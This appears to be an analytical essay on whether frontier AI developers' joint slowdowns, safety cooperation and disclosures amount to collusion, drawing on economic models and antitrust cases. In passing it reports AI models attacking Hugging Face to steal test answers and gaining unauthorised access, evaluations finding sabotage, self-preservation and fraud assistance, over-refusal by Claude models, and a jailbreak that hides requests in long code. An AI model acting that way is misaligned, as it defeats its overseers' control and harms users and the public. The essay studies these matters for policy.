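Anthropic then slowed down on its own. On 30 November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) outlined a law to govern the pace of AI and described steps Anthropic was taking voluntarily. Anthropic had delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that no incident prompted the decision and that Anthropic will wait longer if it isn't satisfied with safety progress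 by January. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic also won't use it for research on making future models more capable.

Critics think this is far too little. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) compares it to driving through fog near the Grand Canyon at 85 km/h instead of 90. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) use a model from the AI Futures Project to estimate that a 14-day wait would postpone superintelligence by 37 days. The effect is so small because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Similarly, in Gan's model, halving the share of computing power spent on capability, from 50% to 25%, lengthens the takeoff period from 18 months to about 22.

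Amodei called six weeks substantial because leading US developers are rarely more than a few months apart. The critics judge the delay by how much it postpones the arrival of dangerous AI. A six-week delay can erase much of a developer's lead while barely postponing that arrival, which is why developers are so reluctant to slow down alone.

### Three explanations

The companies may have learned the same thing at the same time. On the efficiency view, rivals who receive the same news will often respond in the same way, as two skippers both land less fish when they hear that demand is weak. The Hugging Face incident was news of this kind. Amodei wrote that similar but milder incidents had happened at Anthropic and elsewhere, and that every frontier developer should act as if this one had happened to it. Shared news can explain why several companies became more cautious within weeks, but not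 why they wanted limits that would bind everyone.

The collusion view explains that, but the public statements fall well short of what coordination requires. As of September, the companies hadn't said how much they would slow down or when they would start. Evaluators could eventually monitor whether each company slowed down, but nobody had proposed a punishment for one that didn't.

The companies also showed little sign of slowing down that autumn. Ten days after Amodei's essay, OpenAI and Anthropic released cheaper versions of their flagship models within hours of each other. A few weeks before the November delay, the evaluator METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ABC News.

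The private talks that Lehane confirmed had been going on for weeks before the essay. They are more relevant to the collusion view than anything the companies said in public, because players in experiments keep prices high much more often when they can talk freely. If the three companies discussed how to test models, they did customers no harm, but if they discussed launch dates, the subscribers would have a much stronger case than public statements can give them.

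Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects that Anthropic was winning the race when its chief executive proposed to slow it. This is a good reason to look closely at the September proposal, because an agreement to slow down equally would protect the leader's position. It is a weaker objection to the November delay, because a leader that slows down alone gives up part of its lead.

The restraint view fits the companies' statements best. Axios calls their situation a prisoner's dilemma, in which each would race even if the others stopped. Anthropic's offer in June implies a more hopeful situation, in which a developer would stop if it could see the others stop. Such a developer is like those facing a 20% risk of disaster in the earlier example, and mainly needs a way to check on its rivals. But the offer may not be sincere, and a company in a true prisoner's dilemma could make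 the same one.

Gan's model gives a reason to doubt that others will follow one company's example. When one of several equally matched developers slows down a little, the others also slow down only if the commercial prize is large enough compared with what each developer keeps whether or not it wins. With three developers, the prize has to be more than three times that amount. With five, it has to be more than fifteen times that amount, and if it is smaller, the others speed up.

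### Would the delay pay if rivals didn't delay?

Economists looking for collusion often ask whether a firm's conduct would have made sense if it had acted alone. Suppose a developer loses $3 billion of business if it delays a model while its only rival doesn't, and loses none if both delay. The table shows what the delay is worth to the developer, in billions of dollars, for three motives.

| Reason for the delay | Rival doesn't delay | Rival delays too |
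|---|---|---|
| Fixing a flaw that would cost the developer itself $4 billion | +1 | +4 |
| Reducing a shared danger, where each firm's delay is worth $2 billion to each of them | −1 | +4 |
| Saving $1 billion in development costs | −2 | +1 |

Only a developer with a flaw of its own to fix would delay regardless of its rival, which is independent caution. For a developer that fears a disaster or wants to save money, a delay is worthwhile only if the rival delays too. Testing whether a developer would delay alone can therefore show that a delay depends on coordination, but it can't distinguish between these two motives or show whether the coordination is harmful.

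Anthropic's delay looks mostly independent. Amodei announced it after it had already begun, and a company that wanted its rivals to follow would have had reason to tell them earlier. The delay was partly meant to protect the model's weights, the learned values that a thief could copy, and Anthropic would suffer much of the harm from a theft. Gangwar (2026) reports in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* that Anthropic wants other companies to delay too, and asks whether any will.

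Anthropic may have given up less by delaying than it appears. One commenter on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) wrote that safety problems had already slowed OpenAI by about as much that autumn. If Anthropic knew this, it was risking less business than a company whose rivals were moving at full speed. Another commenter asked whether Anthropic had just finished a round of training and would have spent those weeks refining the results anyway. The evaluators inside Anthropic could answer that by checking how the company used its computing power before and during the delay.

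Share prices offer another possible test, which economists have also used to study mergers. If a company gives up business by delaying alone, its shares should fall and its rivals' shares should rise. If all of them are delaying together to save money, all their shares should rise. ABC News reports that Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on 30 November. This is weak evidence of coordination, because the shares had been trading for less than two weeks, other news may have moved them, and investors may have welcomed a lower risk of disaster. OpenAI would be the most useful comparison, but it had put off going public and so had no public share price.

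How a company uses a delay can help show whether it is exercising restraint or cutting costs. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that Anthropic is moving more than 100 technical employees from advancing its models to projects such as alignment. A company that delayed to save money would have less reason to do that.

What ends the delay also matters. Felstead describes a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which a developer pauses when its model fails a test for dangerous capabilities. Other developers then pause work on similar models, and everyone resumes after meeting set safety thresholds. Developers protecting their profits would prefer to pause while their current models were selling well and resume when an outsider caught up. If someone independent ran the tests, developers couldn't choose either date under this scheme.

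### Does a slowdown need an exemption?

The features that make a joint pause work also make it look like a cartel. Felstead points out that firm commitments, duties to notify each other, verification and consequences for cheating would help prove that the companies had an agreement. When rivals agree to limit output, US courts usually condemn the agreement without hearing any justification, and a joint pause might count as such an agreement. It would be easier to defend if each developer signed a separate contract with the same auditor, though one company's failed test would still delay another company's product.

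In November 2026 the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, published its antitrust experts' views on whether a safety slowdown needs special protection (*AI & Antitrust*, 2026). Most opposed a formal exemption but thought guidance from the competition agencies would be useful. Some thought existing law was enough on its own. At least one would accept an exemption, fearing a slippery slope if companies coordinated without clear rules. The Chamber gives no vote counts and doesn't name the experts it quotes, so its summary is only a rough guide to opinion among antitrust specialists.

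One expert warned that industries have often set anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another objected to letting agencies weigh lost competition against other kinds of benefits, because companies could then invoke many other social goals. That worry is sensible for most industries but less convincing where there is a shared hazard.

The companies disagree about how much they need an antitrust exemption. Amodei asked for a narrow one, while Altman was willing to start without it. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, is closer to Altman and argues that existing law already allows more joint safety work than the debate suggests. This argument is more convincing for sharing test methods than for agreeing on a release pace, and much of the confusion comes from discussing the two together.

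A law that limited every developer's speed would largely avoid the problem. Companies that obey a law aren't conspiring, as Felstead notes, and they wouldn't have to tell each other their plans. The government could also take customers and bystanders into account when it set the limit. By November, Amodei was proposing such a law, with speed limits to stop AI from improving itself without restraint.

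But an American law wouldn't bind Chinese developers. Lifland (2026) argues in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the US lead over China, and so would probably require an international agreement. A delay of a few months depends much less on China, and American developers could try one first.

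## Safety effort: does cooperation raise or lower it?

A slower release pace gives developers more time to make their models safe, but they still choose how much effort to put into safety. Economists have modeled similar decisions by firms that first invest in research or quality and then compete for customers. In these economic models, cooperation tends to raise effort when one firm's work helps its rivals, and to lower it when the work mainly takes customers from them.

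### Research first, competition second

In the earlier example, the two fishing boats gained by swapping tricks they already knew. *Cooperative and Noncooperative R&D in Duopoly with Spillovers* (d'Aspremont and Jacquemin, 1988) analyzes how much firms would spend on finding such tricks.

In their model, each skipper first chooses how much to spend on research and then how much fish to land. The price of a crate is again $100 minus the total number of crates, and a crate costs $10 to catch. Suppose that spending 5*x*² dollars a day on research cuts a boat's own cost by *x* dollars a crate and the other boat's by β*x*. The spillover, β, ranges from 0, where the other boat learns nothing, to 1, where it gets the full benefit.

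It is easiest to begin with the second stage. Once research has set both boats' costs, boat 2 lands

q₂ = (90 + (2 − β)x₂ + (2β − 1)x₁) / 3

crates, and earns q₂² before paying for its research. The last term is the effect of boat 1's research. When boat 1's cost falls by $1, it lands more fish, the price drops, and boat 2 lands a third of a crate less. When boat 2's own cost falls by $1, it lands two thirds of a crate more. Boat 2 therefore gains from boat 1's research only if more than half of the saving spills over.

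A developer that chooses its level of research alone ignores how that research affects its rival. Developers that set their research together, but still compete for customers, take this effect into account. They do less research than they would alone when it would hurt the other developer, and more when it would help.

| Spillover | Saving from a boat's own research, deciding alone | Deciding together | Price of a crate, deciding alone | Deciding together |
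|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | $3.78 | $2.48 | $36.97 | $38.02 |
| 0.5 | $3.16 | $3.16 | $36.84 | $36.84 |
| 0.8 | $2.52 | $3.88 | $36.97 | $35.34 |

None of these arrangements produces as much research as would be best for boats and buyers combined. With a spillover of 0.2, for example, the best saving would be $5.82.

If the skippers also colluded on their catch, they would do even more research at a spillover of 0.8 because they would keep more of the gains, but the price would be $51. At low spillovers, firms do the most research when they don't cooperate at all. An inverted inequality in the 1988 paper led to the wrong result on this last point, which d'Aspremont and Jacquemin (1990) corrected in an erratum.

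### Sharing the results or sharing the bill

Firms can raise the spillover by sharing their research results. Kamien, Muller and Zang (1992) compared sharing results with setting research budgets jointly. *Competing Research Joint Ventures* (Kamien and Zang, 1993) summarises their finding that firms that do both charge lower prices and make higher profits than firms that do only one or neither.

The boats show why. In this table the spillover is 0.2 unless the skippers share their results, which raises it to 1.

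| | Saving from a boat's own research | Total saving per crate | Price | Profit per boat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cooperation | $3.78 | $4.54 | $36.97 | $922 |
| Joint budgets only | $2.48 | $2.98 | $38.02 | $930 |
| Shared results only | $2.09 | $4.19 | $37.21 | $964 |
| Both | $4.39 | $8.78 | $34.15 | $988 |

Sharing results without cooperating in other ways leads to free riding. In the example of two competing boats, each skipper does much less research, partly because they can use the other's discoveries and partly because their own now help a competitor. Buyers end up paying slightly more than if the boats had not cooperated. AI developers might likewise cut back on safety research if they could count on rivals to publish their safety fixes.

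This objection to publishing is weaker than it sounds. If the skippers decide alone, the total saving per crate is $4.19 with no spillover, $4.74 when half of the benefit spills over, and $4.19 again when all of it does. Buyers are therefore better off with some openness than with complete secrecy or complete openness, and they are no worse off under complete openness than under complete secrecy, even though the skippers spend only a quarter as much on research.

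Developers could avoid the problem by jointly funding some research and giving everyone the results. Felstead describes the Frontier Model Forum's AI Safety Fund, which supports independent research. If the fund's results are open to all members, it resembles the last row of the table. Felstead also suggests sharing computing power for safety tests, which would be another way to share the cost.

Joint research can reinforce each firm's own research rather than replace it. *The Allocation of Resources to Cooperative and Noncooperative R&D* finds this in a model of two firms that do both at once. In the model, joint research makes up between 20% and 80% of the total, and its share is larger when spillovers are higher.

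d'Aspremont and Jacquemin's erratum also discusses what determines the spillover. General research usually spills over more than work on a specific product, and results are easier to reuse when products are standardised. A new way of testing whether models deceive their users could probably help every developer. A patch for a flaw in one company's software might help nobody else. The case for joint funding is therefore stronger for test methods than for patches.

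### When rivals agree on how good to be

Schinkel and Spiegel (2017), in *Can collusion promote sustainable consumption and production?*, reached a much less hopeful conclusion about cooperation. At the time, Dutch companies were asking for exemptions from competition law for agreements that they said served the public. Supermarkets, for instance, wanted to agree to stop selling ordinary chicken and sell only meat from birds raised in better conditions.

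In the model, two firms choose how sustainable to make their products and then how much to sell. Buyers will pay more for a more sustainable product. We can replace sustainability with safety by supposing each skipper can buy better cold storage, which makes the fish safer to eat. Spending 5v² dollars a day makes each crate worth *v* dollars more to buyers. The boats now land different kinds of fish, so an extra crate from one lowers the other's price by 80 cents instead of a dollar. Neither boat's cold storage helps the other.

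| What the boats agree on | Value of added safety per crate | Price | Profit per boat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $4.00 | $43.57 | $1,047 |
| Safety only | $2.36 | $42.98 | $1,060 |
| Catch only | $8.18 | $59.09 | $1,004 |
| Safety and catch | $2.57 | $56.29 | $1,157 |

Safety is lowest when the boats agree only on how much to spend on safety. Each boat buys cold storage partly to win customers from the other, which gains the two boats nothing when both do it. They save that money by agreeing to spend less. The price falls by 59 cents, but buyers lose $1.64 worth of safety. The German carmakers who agreed on small AdBlue tanks had a similar reason not to compete on cleaner exhaust.

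In the fishing example, safety is highest when the boats agree only on how much to catch. They can't win customers by selling more, so they compete harder on safety. This is a poor argument for a cartel, because buyers pay $59.09 and even the boats earn less than they would with no agreement.

Schinkel, Spiegel and Treuren (2022), in *Production Agreements, Sustainability Investments, and Consumer Welfare*, let the investment change the cost of production as well. Agreements on sustainability still lower investment and harm buyers. Agreements on output can benefit buyers, but only when they are unprofitable, so firms won't make them. The paper also cites a result that with more than two firms, an output agreement always harms buyers.

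A regulator could allow safety agreements only if customers end up no worse off. Schinkel and Spiegel show that firms would then have to choose the same level of effort as without an agreement, so allowing one would achieve nothing. An agreement that only sets a minimum is less risky, because any firm can exceed it. In 1999 the European Commission let washing machine makers jointly stop selling inefficient models while still competing on price and washing performance. But firms in Schinkel and Spiegel's model would have no reason to agree on a minimum above their existing level.

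The main analysis assumes firms can make a binding agreement. Without one, a firm could secretly spend more on safety and take its rivals' customers, so firms would need to monitor each other. Detailed reports to rivals on safety budgets could therefore help keep those budgets low.

### Would the result hold for AI safety?

The two papers' apparent disagreement about cooperation comes mostly from their different assumptions about spillovers. Schinkel and Spiegel's main result assumes no spillovers. They also consider a case where one firm's investment improves the whole industry's reputation, perhaps because buyers hear that firms are doing better but aren't sure which ones.

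They find that coordination then raises investment if the spillover is more than half the ratio used earlier to measure how similar products are. For identical products the ratio is 1, so the threshold is one half, as in d'Aspremont and Jacquemin's model. If the ratio is 0.4, the threshold is 0.2. Frontier models may well have a ratio below 1, since customers don't treat them as interchangeable, which would make it easier for cooperation to raise safety effort. Nobody has measured the ratio or the spillover for AI.

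The type of cooperation matters too. In Schinkel and Spiegel's model, firms agree on how much to invest. If two developers exchange methods for catching dangerous behaviour but each still decides how much to spend on safety, they are more like the boats that share results. The exchange may cause free riding, but it doesn't stop either developer from trying to offer a safer product. An agreement that no developer will test for longer than two weeks would be much more worrying.

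Models in which research improves product quality give similar results to models in which it lowers costs. Yang's *Research Joint Ventures and Cartels in International Product R&D* finds that firms spend the most on improving their products when they share results and set research budgets together. The quality models are relevant here because safety research is usually meant to improve an AI model rather than make it cheaper.

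In Schinkel and Spiegel's model, firms care about sustainability only because buyers will pay for it. The paper's warning therefore applies most directly to safety that customers value and can see.

### Who benefits from the safety?

Developers can win some customers by making safer models, provided that those customers can tell which model is safer. For example, a company that uses an AI agent to manage its files wants one that won't delete them, and a hospital wants a model that doesn't invent facts. The OECD notes that disclosure to consumers, such as energy ratings and nutrition labels, makes firms compete harder on quality, especially where buyers would otherwise struggle to check it. Rivals can read the same information, and customers benefit further if those rivals respond by improving their own products.

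Other measures mostly protect people who aren't customers. Refusing to help someone make a biological weapon protects the public, but few subscribers would pay extra for it. Some might pay less, because a cautious model sometimes refuses harmless requests too. A developer with stricter safeguards could then lose business to a less careful rival.

Competing developers supply too little of this kind of safety. Felstead quotes Jan Leike, who resigned as OpenAI's head of alignment in 2024 and wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a back seat to shiny products". One person's account of one company can't show that competition was the cause, but it matches what the theory predicts.

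Schinkel and Spiegel argue that sustainability agreements look even worse once effects on outsiders are counted, because the agreements lower investment. That is true if the same investment benefits both buyers and outsiders. If it benefits only outsiders, the firms in their model would invest nothing with or without an agreement. Developers need another reason to pay for safety of this kind, such as the law, their own values or fear of a shared hazard.

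Cooperation may raise safety effort if a safeguard would cause a developer to lose business to rivals that don't adopt it. As with a delay, the developer may then find the safeguard worthwhile only if its rivals adopt it too.

However, companies can exaggerate the disadvantage of being the first to adopt a safeguard. Schinkel (2023) suggests asking whether going first puts a firm at a disadvantage, whether an agreement would move the industry to a better outcome, and whether the industry would need the agreement to stay there. The agreement would have to last if each developer could win business by dropping the safeguard alone, but developers could let it lapse if customers came to expect the safeguard.

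### When one accident hurts everyone

An accident at one developer can damage its rivals or help them. The rivals have a reason to cooperate on preventing it only if it would damage them.

Suppose each of three developers can spend $1 billion on containment, which stops AI agents from escaping the systems where developers test them. The spending lowers the chance that a developer's own agents cause a serious accident from 10% to 5%. An accident costs the developer responsible $12 billion. It also costs each of the other two $6 billion, because customers and regulators lose trust in the whole industry.

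A developer deciding alone would save itself $0.6 billion (5% of $12 billion) by paying for containment. That is less than containment costs, so it doesn't pay. But its containment would save the three developers $1.2 billion in total. If all three agree to pay for containment, each ends up $0.2 billion better off.

Now suppose that customers blame only the developer responsible, and each rival gains $3 billion of business from the accident. Containment then saves the three developers only $0.3 billion in total. If it cost $0.5 billion, each developer would pay for it when deciding independently, but the three would choose not to when deciding jointly, so cooperation would make them less safe.

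The same difference affects whether developers want to publish a fix. Suppose one of them discovers a free way to halve its rivals' risk of an accident. If an accident at one developer hurts them all, the discoverer gains $0.6 billion by giving the fix to both rivals. If a rival's accident instead sends customers to the discoverer, giving away the fix costs it $0.3 billion. A developer that fears for the whole industry's reputation therefore has a selfish reason to share safety fixes.

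The incidents of summer 2026 look more like the case where everyone suffers. According to Center for AI Safety's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic*, OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face to steal the answers to a test, and Anthropic then found problems of its own. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) explains that Anthropic's models gained unauthorised access to other systems but hadn't technically escaped, because someone had accidentally given them internet access. By August every major developer had reported cyber incidents, and researchers across the industry were worried.

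Researchers may worry without any developer losing sales, though. Data on whether OpenAI's customers moved to Anthropic and Google after the Hugging Face attack, or used all three less, would better test which case applies.

### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other

OpenAI and Anthropic's exchange of safety tests in the summer of 2025 is a useful case because both companies published their findings, which Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025) reports they did simultaneously. The table draws on the report by OpenAI (2025) and on *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, a summary of Anthropic's results.

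| | OpenAI's tests of Anthropic's models | Anthropic's tests of OpenAI's models |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini |
| What the tests covered | Conflicting instructions, attempts to get around safeguards, invented facts, scheming | Help with misuse, flattery, whistleblowing, self-preservation, sabotage |
| Better results | Claude models were the best at following the developer's instructions when a user's request conflicted with them | o3 behaved better than Claude Opus 4 on most measures |
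| Worse results | Claude models resisted attempts to get around safeguards less well than o3 and o4-mini | GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were much more willing than Claude models to help with misuse, including bioweapons |

Safety can conflict with usefulness, as one of OpenAI's findings shows. On questions designed to make models invent facts, Claude models refused to answer as many as 70% of the time. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini refused less often but invented more facts. A customer could reasonably prefer either behavior, and might not have known about the difference without the tests.

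The exercise left out unreleased models, so it didn't show either company what the other would release next, but it also couldn't catch problems before release. OpenAI had launched GPT-5 by the time the results came out, so customers were reading about models OpenAI was already replacing. The companies switched off some of their external safeguards for the tests, so the results don't show how often ordinary users would have run into these problems.

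The comparison between companies is rough. OpenAI designed some of its tests around weaknesses in its own models, which may have made Claude look better. Anthropic relied heavily on Claude to summarise and score results, and its test set-up may have put OpenAI's reasoning models at a disadvantage.

Nothing in the published reports suggests that the companies agreed on how much to spend on safety or how safe their models should be, so Schinkel and Spiegel's main worry doesn't apply. Publishing the results probably made the companies compete more. VentureBeat's *OpenAI Anthropic cross tests expose jailbreak and misuse risks* presents the findings as a way for businesses to choose between models. If the companies had shown the results only to each other, they might have fixed the same flaws, but customers couldn't have rewarded the company whose model did better.

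It is harder to say whether the exercise made either company work harder on safety. OpenAI reported that Anthropic's findings mostly matched problems it was already working on, though some of the unusual test scenarios were new and useful. OpenAI also pointed to improvements in GPT-5, but GPT-5 came out in early August, too soon after the tests for them to explain much of the improvement.

Repeated exchanges might also tempt two rivals to go easy on each other, since each could embarrass the other in the next round. Independent testers wouldn't face this temptation. OpenAI thought the American and British government institutes were well placed to make such testing more standard.

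Researchers can also test rivals' public models without a deal between the companies. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes four new kinds of failure in frontier models acting as agents, including sabotaging code and assisting fraud. Its authors include researchers from Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute. An earlier report in the same series covered models from across the industry, including Anthropic's own.

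### Are safety practices getting better or worse?

Axios reports that in August 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic were both releasing some models to selected partners first and slowing other releases, and that OpenAI had paused some work. If competition were driving safety down, we would expect the opposite, with developers dropping safeguards when their rivals did. In September, the White House Accord committed six companies to the same layers of controls and audits.

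This is some evidence that practices are improving together, but not much evidence that cooperation was the cause. All of the companies had just had security incidents, and each might have become more careful without knowing what the others were doing.

Their published plans for containing escaped models were much less impressive. ZURB's *Anthropic left Opus 4.6 live after it produced banned content* reports that the group Guidelight AI Standards graded five developers' plans out of 5. OpenAI scored highest, with 3, mostly because it had paused work and described the steps it took. Anthropic and Meta scored lowest, and Meta showed no evidence of having a plan.

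A company that gets a low grade for its published plan may have a better plan that it keeps private. ZURB cites a lawyer's explanation that regulators could treat a very specific promise as deceptive marketing if the company breaks it. Companies therefore have a reason to publish vague plans, but vague plans make it harder for customers to reward careful companies and for rivals to learn from them. A single set of grades also can't show whether plans are getting better or worse, so Guidelight would have to grade the same companies again to find out.

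## Which disclosures carry which risk

Frontier developers disclose information about themselves through several channels, and customers, rivals and governments each see a different part of it. The risk of a disclosure depends on both what it contains and who receives it.

### What developers reveal, and to whom

Developers usually publish a safety report, or system card, with a new model. It describes how the model behaved in tests, including tests for dangerous abilities. They also publish safety frameworks, which explain what they will do if a model becomes too dangerous, such as adding safeguards or holding it back. They also advertise capability scores and launch dates. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic also disclosed that they had paused or delayed training.

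Some reports are compulsory. New York, Illinois and California have safety laws for frontier developers, which their sponsors call the three strongest such state laws in the country (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026, *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*). California's law, passed in 2025, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report critical incidents to a state office. The Frontier Model Forum explains that such incident reports typically go one way, from company to authority, within a set time after the incident. Anthropic also has to publish accounts now that its shares trade publicly. The OECD notes that investors need such information to judge risk, but that rivals can read it too.

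The Forum is the main private channel between rivals. Meserole (2026), its director, lists six members: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. SpaceXAI is not among them. In March 2025 the members agreed to share three kinds of information, which Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* describes:

- flaws in models, such as jailbreaks, which are ways of getting around a model's safeguards
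- threats, such as who is trying to break into a model and how
- "capabilities of concern", such as the ability to help someone build a biological weapon.

The original announcement, Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, instead used the broader term "capability advances", which could include progress of purely commercial interest. According to Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update*, members have exchanged collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. These exchanges are confidential, so outsiders can't check how broadly members interpret the third category.

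Resident evaluators may see more than any of these audiences. Anthropic announced in October 2026 that it had given six people from METR access similar to employees'. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. In November OpenAI announced agreements with METR and three other groups. The groups can publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. METR therefore has access to two direct rivals. Six companies have also accepted audits under the White House Accord.

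### Five ways to sort information

Economists first consider what the shared information is about. They worry most about information on firms' conduct, because firms can coordinate only on things they choose. Oxera, an economics consultancy, expects fewer problems when firms exchange standards or safety records (*Sharing too much?*, 2018).

Age matters because talk about future plans helps firms settle on common terms, while old data is less useful for catching cheats.

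Frequent exchanges let firms react before a cheater has gained much. But one meeting may be enough for firms to coordinate if they discuss their plans. The five Dutch mobile phone operators met once and discussed cutting what they paid dealers for signing up subscribers. Reindl (2010), in *Information Exchanges Among Competitors*, thinks authorities should be highly suspicious of a meeting like this unless the firms have a plausible explanation.

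The fourth feature is how detailed the information is. British tractor makers exchanged figures precise enough to identify most individual sales. The companies could use these figures to handle warranty claims and judge their salespeople, but the European Commission concluded in 1992 that each company's own data and industry totals were enough for these purposes, as Vives recounts in the Swedish Competition Authority volume.

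Detailed disclosures are less risky when they concern something firms have finished competing over. Suppliers of jet fuel at Italian airports could see each other's monthly deliveries to each airline, and Italy's competition authority fined six of them €315 million in total. In the same volume, Cristina Caffarra and Kai-Uwe Kühn argue that this data couldn't have helped the suppliers collude, because they competed for contracts before delivering the fuel. The case was under appeal when they wrote.

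Finally, economists ask whether buyers see the information and can rely on it. American airlines used to post fares in a shared database with the future date when tickets would go on sale. They could withdraw a fare before anyone had bought a ticket, so the authorities feared they were using the database to negotiate. Wood pulp producers also announced prices in advance, but their customers had asked for this and treated the announced price as a maximum. The European Court of Justice decided in 1993 that the announcements and the similarity of the producers' prices weren't enough to prove collusion. An AI launch date is more like the pulp prices if customers can plan around it, and more like the fares if the developer can quietly change it.

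### What Kühn and Vives recommended

Kühn and Vives wanted authorities to intervene only when an exchange of information is likely to help firms collude and unlikely to make them more efficient. They were strictest about individual firms' past prices and output, because these can remove all doubt about whether a firm cheated on a collusive agreement. They were more lenient about information about current demand, which only reduces that doubt.

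In 2001 Kühn applied a similar test to conversations, arguing that authorities should target the kinds of communication that help collusion most and that firms could give up with little loss of efficiency. Private talk about future prices is the clearest case, because firms have no good reason for it. Kühn was also sceptical of private talk about planned production but did not consider it conclusive evidence of collusion. Other economists have argued that American carmakers' production forecasts let them credibly tell each other what they know about demand. An AI developer's training plans are more like planned production than a future price.

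Caffarra and Kühn turned this advice into a procedure. An authority should first explain how firms in the market could collude and what they would need to know. It should then work out how much the exchange adds to what they already know. Finally, if the exchange has real benefits, it should ask whether firms could get them from a less risky exchange. If they couldn't, the authority should drop the case.

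They would also exempt aggregate data and cost data from investigation. They argue that a firm policing a price agreement only has to know whether its rival charged the agreed price, not the rival's costs. Vives is more cautious and considers individual cost data a medium risk.

### Which rules have weakened

Awaya and Krishna showed that industry totals can support nearly perfect collusion, so the exemption for aggregate data now looks too generous. The OECD instead considers whether rivals can work out from the aggregates what individual firms did. Rivals often could in frontier AI, because there are only around five leading developers and they differ in size.

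Economists also have less reason to treat public data as safe. The old rule was based on the assumption that some public information was too hard for rivals to collect in time to use it. Software can now collect posted prices for almost nothing and react within minutes. The OECD cites computer experiments in which pricing algorithms learned to keep prices high by rewarding and punishing each other, without communicating.

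Fixed rules about the age of data have weakened too, because old data reveals more when a market changes slowly. This matters less for AI, where a year-old capability score is little help in predicting a developer's next model. Authorities also have to be careful when they restrict information. Byrne and colleagues found that margins rose when one petrol retailer could no longer see its rivals' prices.

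The rule that a disclosure's risk depends on its subject remains the best supported. None of this research suggests that sharing a fix for a safety flaw endangers competition as much as sharing a plan to raise prices.

### The rules applied to AI developers

The table applies these rules to the main disclosures. Nobody has measured the risks for AI, so the ratings are matters of judgement.

| Disclosure | Risk | Safety value | What a rival could infer | Safer form |
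|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability fixes and threat findings | Low | Others can stop the same attack | Almost nothing about price or pace, and a little about safety effort | Share quickly, without customer lists or product plans, and publish after repairs |
| Safety report on a released model | Low | Customers can compare models | Little beyond what testing the model would show | Publish at launch |
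| Safety framework | Low if each developer writes its own | The public can hold a developer to its promises | Planned safety effort, and how long testing will delay a launch | Publish separately, and agree only on minimum standards |
| Incident report | Low to medium | Others can avoid the same mistake | Whether the developer has paused work | Share the cause and remedy widely, but send business details only to the authority |
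| Capability scores | Low after release, high before | People can prepare for dangerous abilities | Who will lead the market next, and roughly when | Before release, tell evaluators and government, and warn others only of specific dangers |
| Compute figures | Medium, or high for current use | Outsiders can judge how fast AI may advance | Costs, spare capacity and research pace | Publish broad ranges after the period ends |
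| Date and size of the next training run | High | Others can check restraint | The next launch, its likely quality and the capacity left for customers | Let an evaluator check the run against a limit and report only whether it complies |
| Release date | Medium if public, high if private | Outsiders can prepare defences | When to hurry or delay a competing launch | Give customers a date they can rely on, with no private preview for rivals |

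A single announcement can belong in two rows. When OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, other developers learned about a danger they needed to guard against. They also learned something about OpenAI's pace when Altman added that the company had paused training.

### A fix for a vulnerability

Suppose a developer discovers that users can get past its model's safeguards by hiding a forbidden request inside a long computer program. It sends the other members of the Forum some examples and a filter that catches such requests.

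Sharing a fix to a filter is low risk because of its subject. Rivals can't use the filter to agree on a price, find out whether someone has undercut it, or punish whoever did. The risk is low even though the exchange looks risky on the other four features, since the information is current, detailed and private, and developers might share such fixes every week.

Aggregating or publishing the information, the usual ways of making an exchange safer, wouldn't work here. A quarterly average of attacks wouldn't help anyone stop them, and publishing the examples before developers had repaired their models would help attackers. The Frontier Model Forum says that some of its material is too sensitive to release, for similar reasons. Customers can still learn about a flaw once developers have fixed it.

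The developer should leave out its pricing plans and the name of the unreleased model in which it found the flaw, since the filter works just as well without them. If rivals know it will raise prices to cover the cost of running the filter, they can raise theirs too, and naming the model would reveal a future product. The developers also shouldn't agree to install the filter on the same day. The filter doesn't require it, and such an agreement would resemble the American carmakers' alleged agreement on smog devices.

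A members-only exchange can also put other companies at a disadvantage. In the tractor case, the Commission objected partly because the exchange made it harder for new firms to enter the market. A developer outside the Forum may have to discover each flaw for itself, and its customers are at risk until it does. The Forum plans to try sharing with non-members, starting with other frontier developers, which would help both safety and competition.

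### The next training run

Now suppose a developer tells its rivals that on 1 January it will start a training run of 10²⁷ operations, using 500,000 chips that each perform 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. The run will take

10²⁷ / (500,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴) = 5 million seconds,

or about 58 days, so it should finish around the end of February. If the developer usually spends two months on testing, its rivals can expect a launch around the end of April.

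They also know that those 500,000 chips can't serve customers in January and February. If the developer has few other chips, it can't take on many new customers then, so a rival could raise prices with less fear of losing business. Rivals can also use the size of the run to guess how good the next model will be.

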